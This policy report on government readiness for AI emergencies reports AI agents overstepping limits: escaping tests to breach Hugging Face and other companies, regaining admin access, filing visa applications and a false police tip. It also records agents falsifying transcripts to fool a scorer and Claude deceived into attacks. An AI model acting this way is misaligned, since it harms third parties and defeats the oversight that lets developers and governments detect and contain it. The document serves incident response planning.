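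That last power would probably need a new law. A president can tell the FBI and CISA which of them leads, but has no clear general power to make a private data centre switch off a customer's computers. Without such a law, the coordinator could name a lead within the hour to stop the July copies, but the lead might still have to ask the data centres to cooperate.

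## Whether the three threats need the same response capabilities

A response capability is something a government can do to a particular target in a crisis. A lead agency that has to ask data centres for their cooperation lacks such a capability. A government can build one set of capabilities and share it if misuse, loss of control and foreign adversaries all require the same ones, but if each threat requires different ones, sharing saves little beyond communications equipment and office space.

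In August 2026 five researchers published a pilot study that tried to measure how much the required capabilities overlap. It is probably the most direct evidence available, although it consists of structured judgements about invented scenarios. The researchers found that coordination helps in most AI emergencies but rarely decides the outcome, while containment is useful less often but can be decisive.

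### How the pilot study worked

Governments usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the highest-ranked ones. The researchers think this fails for AI because experts' forecasts differ by orders of magnitude. They instead used a method from defence planning to work out what a country would need to be able to do in many different futures.

The scenario library covers four classes of threat: loss of control, biological threats, cyber threats and power concentration, in which AI gives a small group extreme power. Scenarios within each class vary in three features, each with two options. The cyber scenarios, for example, vary in whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts alone or waits for a person's approval. This gives eight combinations per class, or 32 in all, and the library has slightly fewer scenarios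 than that. Varying the features this way makes it harder to write the same vivid story several times.

The researchers define a capability as a function applied to a target. Cutting off a deployed model and cutting off computing power are therefore two capabilities, since a government could be able to do one and not the other. Their full list has 65. Raters take one capability and one scenario at a time and apply three yes-or-no tests and two scales:

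| Criterion | What the raters ask | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the capability meet a need that the scenario creates? | Yes or no; if no, they leave the rest blank |
| Deployable | Could a generally competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation? | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it, because nothing realistic could replace it? | Yes or no |
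| Effectiveness | How much would it change the outcome? | From negligible (the same as doing nothing) to major (it alters the course of the crisis) |
| Externalities | How much harm would the measure itself do? | From low (money and effort only) to severe (for example, harm that lasts years after the measure ends) |

The answers depend on when the government acts, so the raters divide each scenario into points in time. Suppose an AI agent escapes on Monday, the developer notices copies on Wednesday, and the agent reaches a power company on Friday. The raters look for the first point at which the capability is needed, a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act, and the action could still reach its target. For cutting off the data centre, that might be Wednesday, and they would judge effectiveness, necessity and externalities as of then. Because improvising takes longer,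 they judge whether the capability is deployable by the last point before delay makes it less effective or more harmful, perhaps Thursday. They ask whether a government that started from nothing could have it working by then.

The researchers then use decision rules to turn the ratings into priorities. A capability is "no-regret" in a scenario if it is applicable, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. It is indispensable if it is applicable, necessary and at least partly effective. The researchers also look for capabilities that are needed in a scenario but that a government could not improvise. None of these rules uses the probability of a scenario, which the researchers think nobody can estimate.

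### What a government cannot improvise

The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, and each of the 13 received at most two ratings. Twelve of them generally needed advance preparation. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* likewise says a common finding of RAND's research on advanced AI is that governments have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

The need for preparation varied by type of threat. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for power concentration, but only 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber threats. Governments can build on their health departments and cyber agencies for biological and cyber threats, but they have few comparable institutions for loss of control.

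Loss of control was also the most demanding class because some of its scenarios made 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so that missing any one of them would defeat the response. If each capability independently had a 90% chance of working, a response that needed three would succeed about 73% of the time (0.9³), and one that needed 12 would succeed about 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Real failures would not be independent, but a government that had prepared nine or ten capabilities well could still have little ability to respond in these scenarios.

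The researchers use this result to criticise laws that require companies to report AI incidents, such as those in California, the European Union and New York, whose RAISE Act applies from January 2027. These laws rest on the assumption that whoever receives a report can check it, find the cause, contain the problem and repair the damage. An office that can do only some of these things may achieve nothing with the report.

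Scenarios within a threat class differed from each other about as much as the classes did. Two loss-of-control emergencies could therefore need capabilities as different as those for a loss of control and a cyberattack, which weakens the case for a separate institution for each threat. Quarantelli similarly argued that, in natural disasters, warning time and speed matter more than the disaster's label. In one power-concentration scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 capabilities was indispensable. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

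### Coordination helps often and containment can decide the outcome

Coordination did well under the no-regret rule because it was useful in most scenarios and did little harm. It also came up repeatedly in scenarios where only a few capabilities were indispensable. But it rarely decided the outcome, because agencies that share information and agree on who does what still need effective measures to carry out.

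Four of the 13 rated capabilities were forms of containment: cutting off computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. These passed the no-regret test only in existential scenarios, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. The other nine passed it in at least one lesser global catastrophe. Loss of control and power concentration required all four forms of containment. Biological threats required none, presumably because shutting down an AI system does not stop an outbreak. Cyber threats seem to have required three, though the researchers had not yet sorted those scenarios by severity.

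Whether a government should spend more on coordination or containment depends on how it weighs the scenarios. In a hypothetical set of ten equally harmful scenarios, coordination prevents 10% of the harm in nine of them, and containment prevents 80% in three. Coordination helps in more scenarios, but if all ten are equally likely, containment prevents 24% of the expected harm and coordination only 9%. If the three containment scenarios are instead each a tenth as likely as any of the others, and coordination helps in all three, containment prevents about 3% and coordination still about 9%. The researchers chose not to weight their scenarios, because weighting would require the predictions they wanted to avoid. But they admit that leaving weights out is also a choice, since the mix of scenarios in the library then determines how much each kind counts.

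When designing institutions, how hard each capability is to build matters as much as the ranking. Almost any coordinator can keep contact lists and call meetings. Containment requires legal authority over the companies that run the computers, engineers who know how to shut a system down, and an official willing to accept the damage from a shutdown. It is also useful only after something has gone wrong, whereas monitoring is useful as soon as a developer decides to take a risk. A director with a limited budget could easily keep putting containment off.

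The steps for containing a threat by shutting down part of a data centre are much the same whether a criminal or an uncontrolled agent is using it. The decision to shut it down differs, because police might prefer to watch a criminal for another day. One specialist team could therefore hold the technical capability for several threats, while different officials decide when to use it. Gruetzemacher makes the level at which a shutdown is decided depend on the damage it would do, which fits this arrangement better than permanently assigning the decision to one agency.

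The researchers recommend that governments name a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance, if possible down to the section or office. This is in slight tension with their finding that emergencies within a class vary so much, but the lead does not have to hold every capability itself. Its main value may be that somebody starts work in the first hour and notices when one of 12 indispensable capabilities is missing.

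They also propose immediately checking which working relationships already exist with AI developers, other technology suppliers and allied regulators. Chatham House (2026) found that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures, so a government without such relationships may not understand what is happening. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, officials built their response networks during the crisis, when they had the least time.

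Even a government with a good planning system can fail to make anyone responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments. Britain runs a National Capabilities Assessment, which the Cabinet Office led in 2026, but no body has formally been given that job. The country's risk register also treats AI as a chronic (slow and continuing) risk, so the assessment is currently the only route for preparing for a sudden AI emergency. The United States has a different problem to avoid. Its National Planning Scenarios, a fixed set from the mid-2000s, kept shaping the federal list of target capabilities long after the threats had changed.

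### How much weight the ratings can bear

The research team made the ratings itself and treats its rankings as tentative. Ratings are informed guesses for actions no state has ever tried, such as cutting off a model that is spreading through several countries. Two raters are too few to show how much experts would disagree. Rating all 65 capabilities against all 28 scenarios would take 1,820 judgements from each rater.

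The choice of the first 13 capabilities also affects the results. The counts of indispensable capabilities are minimums, since the other 52 might add to them. If those 52 include many that only biological emergencies need, the classes would look less alike.

The raters made some generous assumptions. They assumed a generally competent government, but an agency that has lost a third of its staff, as CISA has, might be unable to improvise even what the pilot counts as improvisable. They also rated each capability as if the later steps that depend on it would be in place. Coordination works mostly through what other people do next, so if it rarely decided the outcome even on that assumption, it would probably achieve less in a government without those people.

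Foreign adversaries are not a class of their own, which is the largest gap when choosing between one office and several. A hostile state can appear as the attacker in a cyber or biological scenario, but no class isolates what is special about states, such as secret intelligence, deterrence and the theft of model weights. The finding that there is as much variation within classes as between them is therefore little evidence on whether counterintelligence belongs in the same office as the rest.

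### What the 2024 scenarios add

Earlier work by Wasil and colleagues partly fills this gap, because one of their three scenarios is a theft by a foreign power. The others are a runaway research system and a model that helps people make biological weapons. In the biological scenario, a developer finds dangerous abilities when testing a model but publishes the weights anyway, because it trusts the safeguards. Within a few months, someone finds a cheap way around them. Anyone can then use the model to make a weapon with less skill and money than before, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

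The three scenarios have much more in common before the damage than after it. The same interviews and hotline could warn of both the runaway system and the unsafe release, though intelligence agencies are more likely to discover a planned theft. In all three, an official has to recognise the warning and get it to someone senior. The responses then differ. For the runaway system, Wasil and colleagues want an immediate halt. For theft and open release, they put nearly all the effort into prevention, through tighter security against theft and limits on publishing weights.

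Some of this similarity arises because the theft scenario reuses the model, the society and the level of government awareness from the runaway scenario. Three scenarios also cannot show whether a capability is useful across a whole class of threat, a problem the 2026 library was meant to fix.

They found gaps at every stage. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report their plans, security measures and safety test results, but a company that noticed something alarming outside a formal test did not have to tell anyone. Even a company that reported a danger might not have had to act on it. Officials had only begun to think about many of the scenarios, and AI was absent from the National Preparedness Report, which reviews how ready the country is for disasters.

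Most of their ten recommendations would help against all three threats. Besides the interviews, the hotline and the coordinating unit, they proposed regular drills and resident inspectors at AI companies, like those at nuclear plants. They wanted written plans with flowcharts, contact details for computing providers, and "red lines" that would trigger a response. They would add AI to the existing National Preparedness System, which lists 32 core capabilities for emergencies of every kind, but would write separate plans for specific AI scenarios.

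In January 2025 President Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures for regulating advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Since October 2026 companies have had voluntary federal channels for reporting control incidents and near misses. Legal duties now come mainly from California and the European Union, and they leave gaps even in serious cases. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but European rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI adds that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that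 rogue agents had breached.

Early drills have focused on cybersecurity. CISA's first exercise on AI incidents involved more than 50 experts from government and industry, SecurityWeek reports. It covered events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of connected systems and data. This scope would include a hacked model and some runaway agents, but not a model that works perfectly while helping someone make a pathogen.

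Protecting model weights has received more attention. NSPM-11 calls on the FBI, the intelligence director's office and the National Cyber Director's office to keep up "deep, proactive" partnerships with the AI industry, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. These partnerships could also provide early warnings of misuse or loss of control, if agents know how to recognize them. The June 2026 executive order told the Office of Personnel Management to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, but those specialists would help more with cyberattacks than with loss of control.

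Responsibilities are clearer than in 2024 but far from settled. More than 400 people attended NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, and NIST still lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work.

### Which capabilities a government could share

Emergency planners often use the same response outline for different kinds of emergency and change the details. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that the Chinese standards committee TC260 has adopted for AI a four-stage framework already used for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. Much of the technical detail is still unwritten. American guidance is developing in a similar way. Nelson describes the latest revision of NIST's general guide to computer security incidents as meant for every organisation's response teams, and the guide is due for an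 update to take account of AI.

The table applies the same approach to the three threats. Entries marked with an asterisk and all entries in the last column are inferences. The rest are based on the pilot study or the scenarios of Wasil and colleagues.

| Capability | Misuse | Loss of control | Foreign adversary threat | Shared or specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing warnings to senior officials | Essential | Essential | Essential | Shared |
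| Coordinating agencies and companies | Useful in most cases | Useful in most cases | Useful in most cases* | Shared |
| Drills, contact lists and written plans | Useful | Useful | Useful | Shared, with separate plans |
| Early warning | Developers' staff, whistleblowers | Developers' staff, whistleblowers, model tests | Intelligence on foreign plans | Partly shared |
| Control of model weights | Prevents an unsafe open release | Limits the spread of copies | The main defence against theft | Partly shared |
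| Cutting off a model or its computers | Little use against a pathogen; more against cyberattacks | Can be decisive | Works only on computers within the government's reach* | Partly shared |
| Explaining why a model acted as it did | Rarely central* | Essential before anyone restarts it* | Rarely central* | Specific to loss of control |
| Finding a human culprit | Essential* | Useful mainly to rule one out* | Essential, often in secret* | Specific to misuse and foreign adversaries |
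| Treating victims and restoring systems | Depends on the damage* | Depends on the damage* | Depends on the damage* | Shared by type of damage |
| Bargaining with a foreign government | Rarely useful* | Useful if rivals are racing to build similar models | Useful against a suspected thief | Mostly specific to foreign adversaries |

A small coordinator could hold most of the shared capabilities. The table gives little support for moving police, spies or doctors into an AI office, because their work there would either be specific to one threat or depend on the damage. A containment team is the best candidate for a new specialist body that handles more than one threat. The engineers who explain a model's behaviour could work in the same team, since they would need many of the same records and contacts. A reserve of outside experts could support them in a large incident.

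Evidence from real incidents could eventually replace much of this guesswork. The October guidance calls for companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did and write after-action reports. Hoefer expects a collection of these reports to help the government distinguish new kinds of failure from those that existing cybersecurity practice can handle. If nearly all loss-of-control incidents over the next few years were of familiar kinds, a containment team inside CISA might be enough.

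## Whether responders can tell the threats apart when an incident begins

A containment team can stop a runaway agent only if a report reaches the team. If criminals, foreign spies and uncontrolled agents look alike on the first day, many reports will go to the wrong office.

Several incidents from 2025 and 2026 show what responders knew at each point. They are not a representative sample, because companies chose to disclose most of them and a newspaper uncovered another. Most happened during tests, so they are weak evidence about models in ordinary use.

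### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face's monitoring software flagged an intruder in its systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that AI agents had carried out the whole attack. Staff had worked this out from more than 17,000 logged events, but they did not know which model the agents used or who was running them. They thought it might be a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or an open model that had none. The company removed the intruder, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement.

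Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that earlier attackers had used AI for single tasks, such as writing phishing emails. An attack that ran by itself from start to finish was new, but either a criminal or a foreign state could have launched it. Under a system with separate offices, Hugging Face would have reported the breach to the police or a cybercrime office, which is roughly what it did.

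OpenAI had seen signs of trouble inside its own network for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to a test of models' hacking skills, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7. Incident response leaders did not yet realise how significant it was that the agents were communicating with each other. The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and were running commands on Hugging Face's computers by July 11.

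OpenAI therefore knew early which test was causing the trouble but misjudged how serious it was. A government office for loss of control would probably have heard nothing at this stage, because the company was treating the events as an internal security problem.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. Another internal alert followed on July 19, and at first nobody connected it with the break-in. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and alerted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the attack to its models on July 21.

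Partly by luck, OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the attack to OpenAI's agents four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it. During those days the police had a report of an unknown attacker, and OpenAI had records of its agents' behaviour. A shared desk could have compared the report with the records, but only if OpenAI had sent it the findings from early July, which no federal law clearly required.

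### Incidents that looked ordinary from outside

On the morning of July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff began reviewing the AI agent's activity within minutes and found that it had tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. They ended all the test runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

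The agents had been acting against real people and organisations since July 25. AISI eventually found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no resulting harm, partly because a human maintainer of the project refused the code.

Unlike AISI, that maintainer saw what appeared to be several people pressing for approval of a code change, which turned out to be malicious. Human attackers do this too. In 2024, someone many researchers suspect of working for a state used the same approach against XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. A maintainer who reported the attempt would probably have contacted GitHub, which hosted the project, or the police.

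AISI would have reported the incident to an office for loss of control. In Britain that office might well be part of AISI, which would then be investigating its own test. In this case AISI notified GitHub and other affected parties, and said it intended to have METR conduct an outside review.

In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular, an outside security firm. The model apparently mistook the three websites for part of the test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July and decided that it did not need to tell the public. Google confirmed the events in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. If one of the three companies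 had noticed the intrusion in May, it would have had good reason to report it as the work of an ordinary hacker.

Two of Anthropic's incidents involved no break-in. In one, a model filed a visa application in May and 19 more in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic found the applications in an internal review and told US officials in early October. A State Department employee who noticed an incomplete application would probably have suspected a careless applicant or visa fraud.

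Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false murder tip through a Philadelphia police website on July 18. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company's delay. If a detective had read the tip, the department might have looked for a person wasting police time. Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest, so an office that watched only the most advanced models could have missed this case.

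### Deliberate use by a state-linked group

Anthropic reported an incident with a different cause in November 2025. The company had noticed suspicious activity by some of its users in mid-September, and spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation while closing accounts and notifying victims and the authorities. The users had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Several security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for outsiders to check this conclusion.

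The activity first looked like misuse to Anthropic, the developer, which recognized it as a foreign adversary threat only after identifying the users. If separate offices handled these threats, a cybercrime office might have received the first report and then had to hand the case to counterintelligence.

The group had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, while the model in the Gemini incident really was doing such testing and strayed outside it. An investigator who read only the models' reasoning might therefore have seen little difference between the cases, since each showed an AI system attacking real companies in the belief that it had permission. The customer's identity was the useful evidence, and a developer can usually look that up faster than it can explain a model's behaviour.

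### Who noticed first

In the table, the "source" is the AI system responsible and whoever was operating it.

| Incident | Time from start to first notice | Who noticed first | Further time to identify the source | Office likely to get the first report under a divided system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-linked group using Claude, 2025 | Not disclosed | Developer | Up to about ten days for the main investigation | Cybercrime, then counterintelligence |
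| Gemini in three companies' systems | Two to three months | Probably the testing firm | Probably almost none | Cybercrime, if a victim had noticed |
| Visa applications | Up to about five months for the first one | Developer | Almost none | Visa fraud staff, if they had noticed |
| Hugging Face | Up to five days | Victim | At least four days | Cybercrime |
| False police tip | About ten weeks | Developer | Almost none | Local police |
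| AISI's test | Up to three days | AISI, as the operator of the test | Under an hour | Loss of control from AISI; cybercrime from the maintainer |

Developers noticed three of the six incidents first, a testing firm probably noticed one, and a victim noticed one. A government body noticed the sixth, but only because it was running the test. No police force, intelligence agency or emergency office noticed any of them first.

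These counts probably exaggerate how often developers notice an incident first. If a victim noticed an intrusion but never learned that an AI agent was behind it, the case would not be on the list. The Hugging Face case is also hard to classify because OpenAI had seen the agents misbehaving before they reached Hugging Face.

Government agencies were bad at noticing AI agents on their own websites. The State Department and the Philadelphia police learned of this activity on their sites from Anthropic. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a third case, in which an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox.

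OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Separate offices could make this kind of delay more common, because a company that must choose between a crime office and a loss of control office has a legitimate reason to keep investigating until it knows which one to call. Letting companies enter "cause unknown" on the report form would remove that reason.

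For now, companies largely decide for themselves when to report and to whom. Starting in January 2027, laws in New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours to report an incident, but Fischer and Presta think no breakout so far has clearly been serious enough to qualify. The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to report.

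### How far developers' records settle the cause

Supporters of separate institutions can reasonably argue that investigators can tell the threats apart early by checking developers' records of what their models do. AISI traced the strange data transfers to its own test in less than an hour. OpenAI traced the June 27 alert to a particular test and linked its agents to Hugging Face about a day after the July 19 alert. If investigators could always do this within a day, an incident sent to the wrong office would not stay there long.

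The reply works much better for a developer that already suspects its own model than for a victim. Hugging Face could not look through every AI company's records, and it didn't know whose to ask for. If the attacker had been running an open model or stolen model weights on private computers, no developer would have had the records.

Records are also useful only if somebody reads them. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) revealed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pointed out in a letter to the company that the earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts, but SecurityWeek reports that the scan missed a separate batch. The company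 found that batch in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a fourth break-in, from January, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months.

Agents may also tamper with the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications it saw were small. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scorer, not the police, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts. An investigator would still want a second set of records that the agents could not reach, such as network logs.

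The amount of material was a bigger obstacle. METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and they relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse them. Their findings appeared on August 26, about five weeks after OpenAI knew its models were responsible. AISI identified its agents in under an hour, but it did not publish its analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did until October 23, according to its list of publications. A duty officer can decide which computers to disconnect without that analysis, but an engineer deciding whether it is safe to run the model again probably has to wait for it.

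Governments generally have to ask for these records. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained in September that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested. An individual member of Congress cannot compel a company to hand over documents. An agency with legal powers might have more success getting them, though perhaps not on the first night of an incident.

Even with complete records, people can disagree about what type of incident occurred. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, thinks the details point to human error, because the test was apparently set up wrongly. Someone else could call the same event a loss of control, since nobody had told Gemini to enter those companies' systems. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that agents' behaviour does not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident. The company now plans to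 bring its alignment, safety and security teams under one response protocol, with clearer rules about who can stop a model. A government with separate institutions would face the same problem, made harder because its teams would belong to different agencies.

The cause is therefore usually unclear to victims at the start, but often clear to developers. A government could narrow this gap by giving a shared desk the contact details of each main developer's security team. When a victim reported an attack by unknown agents, the desk could send every team the same technical clues and ask whether they matched its own systems. If someone had done this on July 16 with the evidence from Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had a reason to re-examine its early July incident before the next alert. If the teams said no or didn't reply, that would not prove an outsider was responsible, because a developer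 might have missed something.

Better monitoring would also help responders tell the threats apart. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, but it suggests that the source of some future incidents will be known before anyone is harmed.

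### What responders can do before they know the cause

Hugging Face did most of the right things without knowing who had attacked it. It closed the flaws that let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled credentials and hired outside investigators. It would have needed to do this whether the agents belonged to a gang, a foreign intelligence service or OpenAI. AISI likewise stopped its tests long before it could explain what the agents had done.

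Early action can be the same for all three threats because it depends mainly on what is happening to the victim's systems. For example, stolen passwords work until someone cancels them, whatever the intruder's motive.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders are expected to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert from the company's monitors is a false alarm. Such a rule could have changed the June 27 decision to let the test continue. It suits a company that can restart a test the next morning, but a government would need to be more careful about applying it to a model that hospitals were using.

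The victim's clean-up does not stop the agents at their source. Hugging Face had secured its systems by July 16. On July 19, agents powered by another OpenAI model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. Stopping them required OpenAI to realise what was happening, and it did not shut down the last known version of the models involved in the original attack until July 29. Responders therefore need to search for the source while the emergency is still under way.

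### Where a wrong guess costs most

Some measures are cheap if the guess behind them turns out to be wrong, and others could start a war. Suppose officials suspect a particular cause with probability *p* and are considering a measure that suits only that cause. Let *W* be the harm done by taking the measure if the suspicion is wrong, and *D* the harm done by waiting for better evidence if it is right. Acting at once has the lower expected cost when

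*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that disconnecting a few suspect machines for a day does 2 units of harm if they are clean, and that leaving them connected does 50 if they are compromised. Officials should then disconnect them if the probability that they are compromised is above about 4%. Now suppose that retaliating against an innocent country does 100 units of harm, and that waiting a day to answer a real attack does 5. Officials should then wait unless they are more than 95% sure that the country is responsible.

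Treating an accident as a foreign attack is probably the most damaging mistake. Participants in RAND's Los Angeles exercise treated China as an enemy or a partner depending on whom they suspected. If US officials had blamed a foreign government for the Hugging Face break-in between July 16 and 20, they might have threatened a country that had nothing to do with it while the agents were on an American company's systems.

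Measures against a foreign adversary can be severe even well short of war. In June 2026, for example, export controls took Anthropic's models off the market. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the Trump administration first threatened the controls after learning, according to the White House, that an organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The administration's concern may have been justified, but the controls would have harmed customers just as much if it had been based on a misunderstanding.

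The main harm from the opposite mistake, treating a foreign attack as an accident, is lost secrecy. A developer that finds a fault in its own tests should warn the people affected, and publishing the details helps other companies. But if a foreign service is behind the incident, the same openness alerts it that it should cover its tracks. Officials can reduce this risk by asking the developer to withhold technical details for a few days while it warns the victims privately.

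Police who mistake a runaway AI agent for a human criminal may spend days looking for a person who does not exist. They might also find nobody to charge, since the main US computer crime law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, as Fischer and Presta explain. The delay matters more than the failed prosecution because the agent keeps running while police search.

If engineers mistake a criminal's agent for a runaway one, they may withdraw a model from all its users while the criminal switches to another model. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Tech companies play whack-a-mole with rogue AI* that South Korea's president spoke of "considerable public concern" after hackers used an AI system in recent attacks there. Shutting down one model might have reassured people, but the hackers would still have been at large.

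Waiting does more harm the longer it takes to get an answer. In the retaliation example, if officials needed four days instead of one and each day did 5 units of harm, the threshold for retaliating would fall from about 95% to 83%. A government that can get a reliable answer from developers within a day can therefore demand more certainty before blaming a foreign state than one that has to wait for two companies to notice that they are cancelling the same passwords.

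## What happened when governments merged or separated emergency functions

No government has merged its offices for AI emergencies and then faced a serious one, so evidence on whether merging helps has to come from other kinds of emergency. FEMA, the US disaster agency, has the most useful history because hurricanes tested it under three different arrangements. President Carter assembled it from scattered programmes in 1979, a new director removed most of its national security work in 1993, and Congress put it inside a much larger department in 2003.

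FEMA had both successes and failures as an independent agency, and again after it joined the Department of Homeland Security. Whether it was independent therefore explains less about its performance than either side of the debate over AI offices might hope. Its history is better evidence of what happens inside a merged body when one mission has more money and political support than the others.

### FEMA as an independent agency

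In 1977 the state governors asked the president to put all federal disaster work into one office under one director, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). Two years later President Carter created FEMA to coordinate help after disasters and run civil defence, which at the time mostly meant preparing for a nuclear attack.

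The political scientist Patrick Roberts writes in *FEMA after Katrina* (Hoover Institution, 2006) that the merger that created FEMA improved matters by giving the White House, the states and the National Guard one place to call. But one participant compared it to making a cake with the milk still in the bottle and the flour still in the sack. Carter wanted to avoid a fight with Congress, so he moved the staff, political appointees and procedures of more than 100 programmes into the agency largely as they were.

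Civil defence grew under President Reagan, and FEMA built one of the world's most advanced emergency communications networks to keep the government running after a nuclear attack (Charles Perrow, *Using Organizations*, 2005). The network was secret, so FEMA's disaster staff could not use it. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, the hurricane team lost its communications and bought walkie-talkies from Radio Shack. President George H. W. Bush eventually sent his transportation secretary and a group of generals to take over.

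The merger put the satellite phones and the people who needed them in the same agency, but secrecy rules still kept the phones from those people. Similar rules might keep engineers in a single AI office from learning that a model had been stolen.

In 1993 President Clinton appointed James Lee Witt, who had run Arkansas's emergency services, to lead FEMA. Witt closed its national security division, reassigned more than 100 defence and security staff, and removed the security clearances of nearly 40% of the employees who had them. When floods hit the Midwest that summer, FEMA sent communications vehicles that it had reserved for national security. Within a few years, experts, disaster victims and FEMA's own employees thought well of the agency.

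FEMA was independent both when it failed in 1992 and when it recovered, so independence can't explain the change. Closing the security division clearly freed useful equipment, but Witt also brought in experienced deputies, had easy access to the president and won over the chairs of 20 congressional committees. The Senate inquiry into Hurricane Katrina, in its chapter *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, reports that outside reviewers in 1994 called his appointment the "greatest plus" for the agency. Money helped too. Roberts notes that presidents declared more disasters each year after 1993, and some of the praise came from people who received more aid than before.

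Witt called his approach "all hazards", but it favoured natural disasters. He refused to take on more terrorism work because he thought the threat was too unpredictable for FEMA to address well. A longtime employee told Roberts that Witt "reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others". The director of an AI office could refuse to take on more work on loss of control for equally sensible reasons, and look successful until a serious incident happened.

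### The move into the Department of Homeland Security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress merged 22 agencies with about 180,000 employees into a new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) (*Management Lessons of 9/11*, 2011). FEMA joined in March 2003. The department's supporters in Congress expected it to handle natural and human-caused disasters better because the Coast Guard, border agencies and emergency managers would all answer to one secretary.

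President George W. Bush at first opposed creating the Department of Homeland Security, then proposed a far larger department than anyone else had suggested. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006), in *Crisis Bureaucracy*, argue that he did this partly to weaken domestic programmes. He gave the agencies new security duties but promised no extra money, which forced them to take resources from older duties such as protecting the marine environment. Cohen and colleagues leave it to historians to settle how far the White House planned this. Whatever the motive, an agency with a new task and the same budget has to do less of something else. Cohen and colleagues also find that many legislators and employees understood this danger at the time.

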